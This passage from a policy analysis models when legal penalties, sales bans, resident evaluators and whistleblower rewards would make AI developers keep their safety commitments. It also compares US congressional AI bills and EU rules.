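
### Whether developers rewrite promises before breaking them

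Developers would probably revise their promises before breaking them, since open revision should usually harm them less. The record only partly supports this, because xAI and OpenAI both went ahead with disputed releases without first changing the rules at issue. Developers seem to interpret a promise conveniently when it threatens a single release, and to rewrite it when it will keep getting in the way, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

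The risk tiers allegedly missing from OpenAI's reports are harder to explain. Publishing a tier takes almost no effort and anyone can see when one is missing, so OpenAI should have had little reason to leave it out. Perhaps the company hadn't done the underlying assessment, and the visible gap came from skipping work that outsiders couldn't see. That would fit the prediction, but there is no evidence for it, and the theory would be untestable if every visible failure could be attributed to a hidden one.

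A simpler explanation is that visibility protects a promise only if someone who sees the breach can act on it. OpenAI had a defense based on its framework's loose wording, and California had never penalized anyone under SB 53. OSHA's press releases improved safety only where unions were strong. So if the attorney general stopped bringing cases, even the most visible duties could weaken, particularly those that customers and employees don't care about.

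### How far the comparison with other industries holds

Most of the evidence consists of averages across hundreds or thousands of workplaces, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers. If weaker enforcement led those five to cut monitoring by an average of 20%, each could have cut it by a fifth, or one could have stopped completely while the other four changed nothing. One careless company might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so the average is a poor measure of the danger.

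Researchers could use satellites to measure pollution without relying on the polluters, but they have no comparable way to measure AI safety and no agreed unit for measuring compliance. Martino Lena argues that improving evaluation science won't settle what counts as "harmful", because that is partly a value judgment. Vague standards also make it hard to tell a developer that has cut corners from one that has found a cheaper way to achieve the same safety.

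An AI developer could also lose far more by delaying a model than a coal plant saves by turning down its pollution controls for a few weeks. Developers are therefore more tempted to cheat, but they have more to lose from a scandal. Uuk's newsletter cites Kristo Lehtonen of Sitra, a Finnish public fund, who argues that the high stakes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock-market listings encourage risk-taking. But a listing would also expose the companies to lawsuits if they misled shareholders about safety.

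Many people who work on AI safety believe that the technology could kill a great many people, while few precipitator operators at coal plants believe that about one day's smoke. Some AI staff would resist cuts to safety work that regulators can't see, and might make those cuts public. This work could therefore last longer than the comparison with coal plants suggests, particularly at companies where those employees have influence. It could also fail suddenly if they resigned together.

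### What would count against the prediction

A court ruling on the EU's research exemption would test this prediction fairly well. If the court exempted internal research, enforcement would fall for models used inside a company but not for models on the European market. Researchers could then compare the two, much as the shutdown study compared particles with gases. If the prediction is right, developers would check a smaller share of what their internal models do, while their monitoring of released models would stay about the same. If neither had changed after two years, the prediction would be wrong about its most important case.

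Evaluators would need access to the companies' logs to find out whether monitoring had weakened. They should measure the share of activity that developers check rather than how much they spend, since cheaper monitoring software could reduce spending without reducing coverage. They could also track how long incidents go unnoticed. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident, and such delays would probably grow if developers monitored less closely.

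The predicted order of decline could also be wrong. If developers stopped publishing model reports while outside evaluators found their testing and internal monitoring as thorough as before, visibility and cost would matter much less than the evidence from other industries suggests. If developers openly broke several more clear, numerical promises without first trying to revise them, that would count against the idea that they rewrite commitments before breaking them. A fall in reported incidents would prove nothing either way, because companies find fewer incidents when they search less.

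## How much enforcement would make compliance pay

The compliance condition also gives the break-even probability, p*, which is the enforcement probability at which a breach gains a developer nothing on average:

p* = g / (F + R)

As before, g is the gain from the breach, F the legal penalty and R the reputational penalty. Outsiders don't know g or R for any developer, so the values used here are guesses. Even rough guesses show that some current penalties are too small by a factor of hundreds, while others might be enough.

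### The price of a skipped test

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion skips some tests it promised to run. Releasing the model sooner earns it an extra 5% of one month's revenue, or about $208 million. The maximum fine for a single violation of California's law is $1 million, so the developer would gain about $207 million even if it were certain to be fined. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion, so p*, the chance of being fined at which the developer would break even on average, is about 14%.

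That 14% is the same for a developer of almost any size, because the gain and the fine both grow with revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion would gain $42 million and risk a $300 million fine. A company that earns most of its money outside AI is easier to deter, because the EU bases the maximum fine on total turnover. If a company with a turnover of $400 billion owned the same AI business, the maximum fine would be $12 billion and p* would fall below 2%. California's penalty is fixed, so it deters developers less as they grow.

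The gain from breaking a commitment is the least certain assumption. Running a minor test might delay a release by a day, while keeping a promise to hold a model back could make a developer lose its lead. The table therefore includes gains ten times smaller and ten times larger. Where it covers reputational damage, it uses a loss of $500 million. It also puts the EU's share of the developer's revenue at a fifth, so a three-month sales ban there would cost $2.5 billion.

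| What a sanctioned developer loses | p* if it gains $21 million | p* if it gains $208 million | p* if it gains $2.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One California penalty | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| One California penalty and reputation | 4.2% | 42% | Cannot deter |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | 12% | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Maximum EU fine | 1.4% | 14% | Cannot deter |
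| Maximum EU fine and reputation | 1.0% | 10% | Cannot deter |
| Three-month EU sales ban | 0.8% | 8.3% | 83% |
| Maximum EU fine, reputation and sales ban | 0.5% | 4.6% | 46% |

These figures treat revenue as profit. If half of the extra revenue were spent on running the model, the middle gain would be $104 million, and p* for the EU fine would fall to 7%. But the Commission may impose less than the maximum. With the full middle gain, a fine of 1% of turnover would raise p* to 42%.

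American authorities fined only about 6% of the paper mills' violations, which is less than half the 14% enforcement probability at which compliance would pay. At 6%, compliance would pay only if the developer lost about $3.7 billion each time an authority fined it. In the earlier example, an authority lost most of its lawyers and the enforcement probability fell from 30% to 10%. That drop would lead this developer to stop complying with EU rules.

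The reputational loss, R, could matter far more than the fine or hardly at all. If a developer worth $500 billion lost the same share of its value to reputational damage as companies that published false accounts did, R would be roughly $127 billion and p* would be under 0.2%. If it lost only as small a share as polluters do, p* would stay at about 14%. The larger loss is plausible mainly if the developer lied to investors about the test, so lying about a test may be much riskier than skipping it.

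If the press had a 30% chance of exposing the skipped test regardless of what the authorities did, and exposure cost the developer $500 million, the developer would expect to lose $150 million from exposure alone. The expected fine would then have to cover only the remaining $58 million, and the EU's maximum fine would do so if the probability of enforcement were about 4%.

### Daily fines, court orders and sales bans

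Counting violations differently could make a capped penalty much larger. California's law doesn't specify how to count them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set a maximum of $1 million per violation and treat each day as a separate violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

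Even if the penalty were certain, a breach would have to last 209 days before daily fines exceeded a gain of $208 million. With a 30% chance of a sanction, it would have to last almost two years. Daily fines therefore do little to deter a developer from skipping a test in the rush before a release, unless a court decides that the violation continues until the developer runs the test. They are better at deterring a developer from leaving out a safeguard for years, and they give a developer already in breach a reason to stop.

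An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, ends a breach but lets the developer keep what it has already gained. In the earlier example, a developer saved $18 million a year by monitoring only a tenth of its internal transcripts. If a court ordered it to resume full monitoring after two years, it would keep $36 million. A judge could also make the developer hand over those savings, as California has asked in its suit against OpenAI. But if the chance of such an order is 30%, the developer still keeps 70% of the savings on average, so making the breach unprofitable also requires a further penalty.

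A developer that defies an order is more likely to be caught, because the authority is already watching. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobedience. An early release worth $208 million a month earns about $7 million a day, so at the maximum fine, defiance would lose money if the chance of being fined were above about 70%. That chance should be high for a model on public sale and lower for one used inside the company. Anyone who willfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, so managers would bear some of the risk personally.

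A sales ban is the only sanction in the table that can deter the largest gain on its own. It would also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, so an authority might rarely use it. If the Commission banned sales after 5% of breaches, the expected loss would be $125 million. Imposing the maximum fine after 10% of breaches would deter more, because the expected loss would be $150 million.

### When rivals break their promises too

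So far the gain from a breach has been fixed, but it may be larger if a developer's competitors are already breaking their commitments. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. If both run the promised tests, or if both skip them, they release at the same time and earn 1,000 each. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and earns 1,100, while the other earns 700. A sanction costs 1,000.

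When the rival complies, a developer gains 100 by skipping the tests, so p* is 10%. When the rival has skipped them, a developer earns 700 by running the tests and 1,000 by skipping them, so the gain from skipping is 300 and p* rises to 30%. The table shows what one developer earns on average when the enforcement probability is 20%.

| | Rival runs the tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
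| Developer runs the tests | 1,000 | 700 |
| Developer skips the tests | 900 | 800 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so both complying and both breaching are stable outcomes. If both are in breach, each would earn 1,000 instead of 800 if they returned to compliance together, but neither gains by returning alone. Both outcomes are stable at any enforcement probability between 10% and 30%.

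In such an industry, a temporary drop in enforcement can reduce compliance even after enforcement recovers. If the probability fell from 20% to 8%, both developers would skip their tests. Raising it back to 20% wouldn't restore compliance, because each developer's rival would now be skipping tests too. The authority would have to raise the probability above 30% or persuade both developers to resume testing at the same time. A competitor in a country with no such rules would have a similar effect, because its conduct would keep p* at 30% for the developers the authority can reach.

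This result holds only if falling behind costs more than getting ahead earns. If the faster developer earned 1,100 and the slower one 900, a developer would gain 100 from a breach whatever its rival did. If getting ahead earned an extra 300 and falling behind cost only 100, one developer would skip the tests at 20% and the other would comply. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause, which suggests that developers fear falling behind. But the company was defending its own decision, so this is weak evidence about the actual sums.

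Widespread breaches can also reduce the sanction. If every developer has broken the same promise, customers who want a careful developer cannot switch to one, so R falls. The authority may also have too few lawyers to sue everyone. Suppose it can pursue only one developer at a time, and that developer then faces a 40% chance of a sanction. If two developers are in breach and the authority picks one at random, each faces a 20% chance, which is too low to persuade either to comply.

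The authority could solve this problem without hiring anyone by announcing in advance which of the two developers it would pursue first. That developer would face a 40% chance of enforcement whatever its rival did, so it would comply. The rival would then know that if it broke its commitments, it would be the only one to do so and would face the same 40% chance, so it would comply too. Courts might object to an arbitrary order, but the authority could reasonably start with the developer that has the worse record.

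### Fines larger than the company

Legislators could strengthen weak fines by raising them, but only up to the value of what a firm owns. The firm can't pay more than that, so a larger fine or damages award adds no deterrence. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this limit in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a safeguard costing $3 billion would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is worth having because it would prevent $5 billion of damage on average. But a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard reduces the developer's expected loss by only $2.5 billion. The developer therefore saves money by leaving the safeguard out, even if it is certain to lose everything after a disaster. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts, there would be no penalty.

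An authority can avoid much of this problem by penalizing the missing safeguard before any disaster happens. If skipping the safeguard saved $3 billion and the authority had a 20% chance of detecting and sanctioning the omission, a penalty above $15 billion would make the safeguard worth buying, and a company worth $500 billion could pay that. But a company can't pay more than it's worth, so penalties stop working when enforcement is too unlikely. If the chance of enforcement were below 0.6%, even a fine that took the whole company wouldn't be enough to deter it from skipping the safeguard.

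Holding developers liable after the fact is more useful for harm on the scale of the 2026 break-ins, which they could afford to pay for. Liability gives them a reason to prevent such incidents even where no regulator has written a rule.

### Three bills in Congress

The main congressional proposals of late 2026 rely on checks before harm occurs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system and would let the government block dangerous models.

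The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The act would also include civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval for each advanced model before its release, but independent organizations would do the testing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also uses independent organizations, and has no binding federal safety standards.

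Requiring approval makes violations easier to detect. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer skipped a test, but a regulator knows whether it has approved a model that is on sale. A developer could still win approval with poor evidence, so the regulator's harder task would be judging that evidence. MONITOR's approval also comes at release, which would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. SAFE's tests would come earlier, before internal use, but that may still be too late for a model that causes harm during training.

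The July version of FRONTIER would close a gap in California's incident reporting by counting any loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. The developer would have 72 hours to report it. Hashim and colleagues don't say whether Trahan's revision keeps this definition.

SAFE's biggest weakness may be its timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. Developers would have a reason to finish their riskiest work in that time. One Republican backs SAFE, and none backs the other two.

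Developers are trying to influence the result. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### Cheaper ways to raise the odds

Raising the probability of enforcement can deter breaches even when a firm couldn't pay a larger fine. An authority that detects 20% of breaches, acts on half of those and wins 80% of its cases would have an enforcement probability of 8%, below the 14% needed for the EU's maximum fine to deter the skipped test. Winning every case would raise the probability only to 10%, but detecting 40% of breaches instead would raise it to 16%, which is enough.

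Requiring a developer to keep **complete, continuous records** of its tests and of what its models do would let an authority discover a breach long after it happened. If investigators had a 5% chance of finding the breach each year, they would have a 23% chance of finding it within five years. This would help most when an authority is short of staff for only a year or two. The July FRONTIER text would make the largest developers keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years, which is less than keeping every log. Storage should be a minor expense for companies that already keep hundreds of millions of transcripts. However, someone still has to read the records, as the coal plants showed when closer oversight ended.

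Resident evaluators, who work inside a company, can see internal models and unfinished tests, where developers would probably cut back first. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

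California's estimate for its own AI expertise program works out to $250,000 a year per employee. At that rate, ten evaluators at each of five developers would cost $12.5 million a year. If the government had to pay four times as much to attract good people, the cost would be $50 million, still less than a quarter of what one developer gained from the skipped test. If evaluators raised detection from 20% to 60%, the enforcement probability would triple to 24%. The main danger is that evaluators would come to see a developer's problems as its managers do, or hope to work there. Rotating them between developers would reduce that risk and let them compare practices.

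**Auditors the firm doesn't choose**

The July FRONTIER text would adopt some of the reforms that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. The Commerce Department would license the verifying organizations and check their independence. Each would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The government could also order another assessment to try to reproduce the findings, much as technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

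But each developer would still hire its own verifier. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct, so their main reason to be strict would be the risk of losing their license. A developer that rejected a verifier's advice wouldn't necessarily be fined. The bill would penalize developers for refusing access or failing to respond, but later regulations would determine when they must make corrections. Having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund would cost little more, since developers could finance the fund through fees.

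**Whistleblower rewards.** If 20 employees know about a breach and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 33%. If a reward raised each employee's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 64%. For an authority that acts on half of the breaches it knows about and wins 80% of its cases, the probability of enforcement would rise from 13% to 26%.

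A whistleblower reward has to be large enough to matter to well-paid researchers who may never work in the industry again. A reward of one fifth of the fine would be $200,000 under California's maximum penalty and $300 million for a $1.5 billion fine. Authorities that can impose only small fines would therefore do better to pay a fixed reward. Combining a percentage reward with daily fines would be a mistake, since an employee could earn more by delaying a report while the fine grows. The Great American AI Act draft includes whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum. The July FRONTIER text neither protects nor rewards whistleblowers, though it would let members of the public report incidents confidentially.

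Under escalating enforcement, an authority could reserve its most burdensome checks for developers that have already broken a promise. Suppose a violator must get approval for every release over the next two years, and each approval takes a month. If the developer loses $208 million per month of delay and has six releases planned, the sanction would cost it $1.25 billion, almost as much as the EU's maximum fine. Its p*, the break-even probability of being sanctioned, is 17%. The authority wouldn't have to collect any money, and the developer could regain lighter treatment through good conduct, as the theory of escalating enforcement requires. However, someone would still have to detect the first breach.

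Resident evaluators look like the best investment for an industry this small, because they can find breaches that leave no trace outside the company. Records make their work easier and cost little. Whistleblower rewards are a useful backup if the evaluators become too friendly with the company. These judgments rest on experience with other industries and on invented probabilities, because no government has tried any of these designs on AI developers long enough to measure the effect.

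### What tougher enforcement could spoil

Larger penalties may lead developers to disclose less. A discount for self-reporting can offset this, but only if enforcement is strong enough. With a fine of $1.5 billion and an enforcement probability of 20%, staying silent costs a developer $300 million on average. A reduced fine of $250 million would give the developer a reason to report and would still exceed the $208 million it gained from the breach. At an enforcement probability of 10%, silence costs only $150 million on average, so no discount can both encourage reporting and deter the breach. In either case, fear for their reputation could still keep some developers silent.

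Developers can also respond to enforcement by promising less, and this problem is harder to solve. If an authority detected 60% of breaches and acted on 80% of them, but courts upheld only 20% of its sanctions because a framework said "appropriate" in its key provisions, the enforcement probability would still be below 10%. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government, rather than companies, set binding standards. SAFE would do this. The July FRONTIER text would have Commerce write minimum requirements for frameworks, which could at least rule out the vaguest wording.

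Martino Lena doubts that regulators can set fixed safety standards for such a fast-moving technology. She proposes that the EU's AI Office list the judgments developers make at each stage of a model's life, and that developers explain each one. For instance, developers could choose how to treat a model's refusals in a dangerous-capability test, but they would have to state their choice and the reason. Regulators could easily detect and penalize a missing explanation. Punishing a bad one would be harder, though regulators could compare it with other developers' answers. Neither fixed standards nor required explanations would protect voluntary promises that go beyond the legal minimum, and developers may well drop some of those.

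Delay is another cost. If five developers of this size each released four models a year, and approval delayed every release by a month, together they would lose about $4.2 billion a year. The delay would be worth that cost if it cut the annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by more than 0.42 percentage points, but nobody can currently measure such a change. Customers would also wait longer for useful models. Smaller companies would find the same paperwork harder to afford, which is a reason to limit the heaviest duties to the largest developers. FRONTIER's July text does this by applying its verification rules only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

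Mistakes by the authority weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. If compliant developers also face some chance e of a sanction, breaking a promise adds only the difference, and a developer complies when

g ≤ (p − e)(F + R).

With p at 20% and e at 8%, the EU's maximum fine deters violations that gain a developer up to $180 million, so it would not prevent the skipped test. An authority that doubled its cases by bringing weak ones could reduce compliance. This is a particular danger in AI because experts disagree about how to interpret many tests.

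The July FRONTIER text includes some safeguards against mistaken emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing one. The first order would expire within 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify it. Courts could review that first order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. If the order wrongly delayed a release for the full 45 days, the developer would lose about $312 million. Wrongly allowing a dangerous model to be released could cost far more, which is the argument for accepting some mistakes in emergencies. Fines for past conduct are not urgent in this way, so an authority can take the time to get them right.
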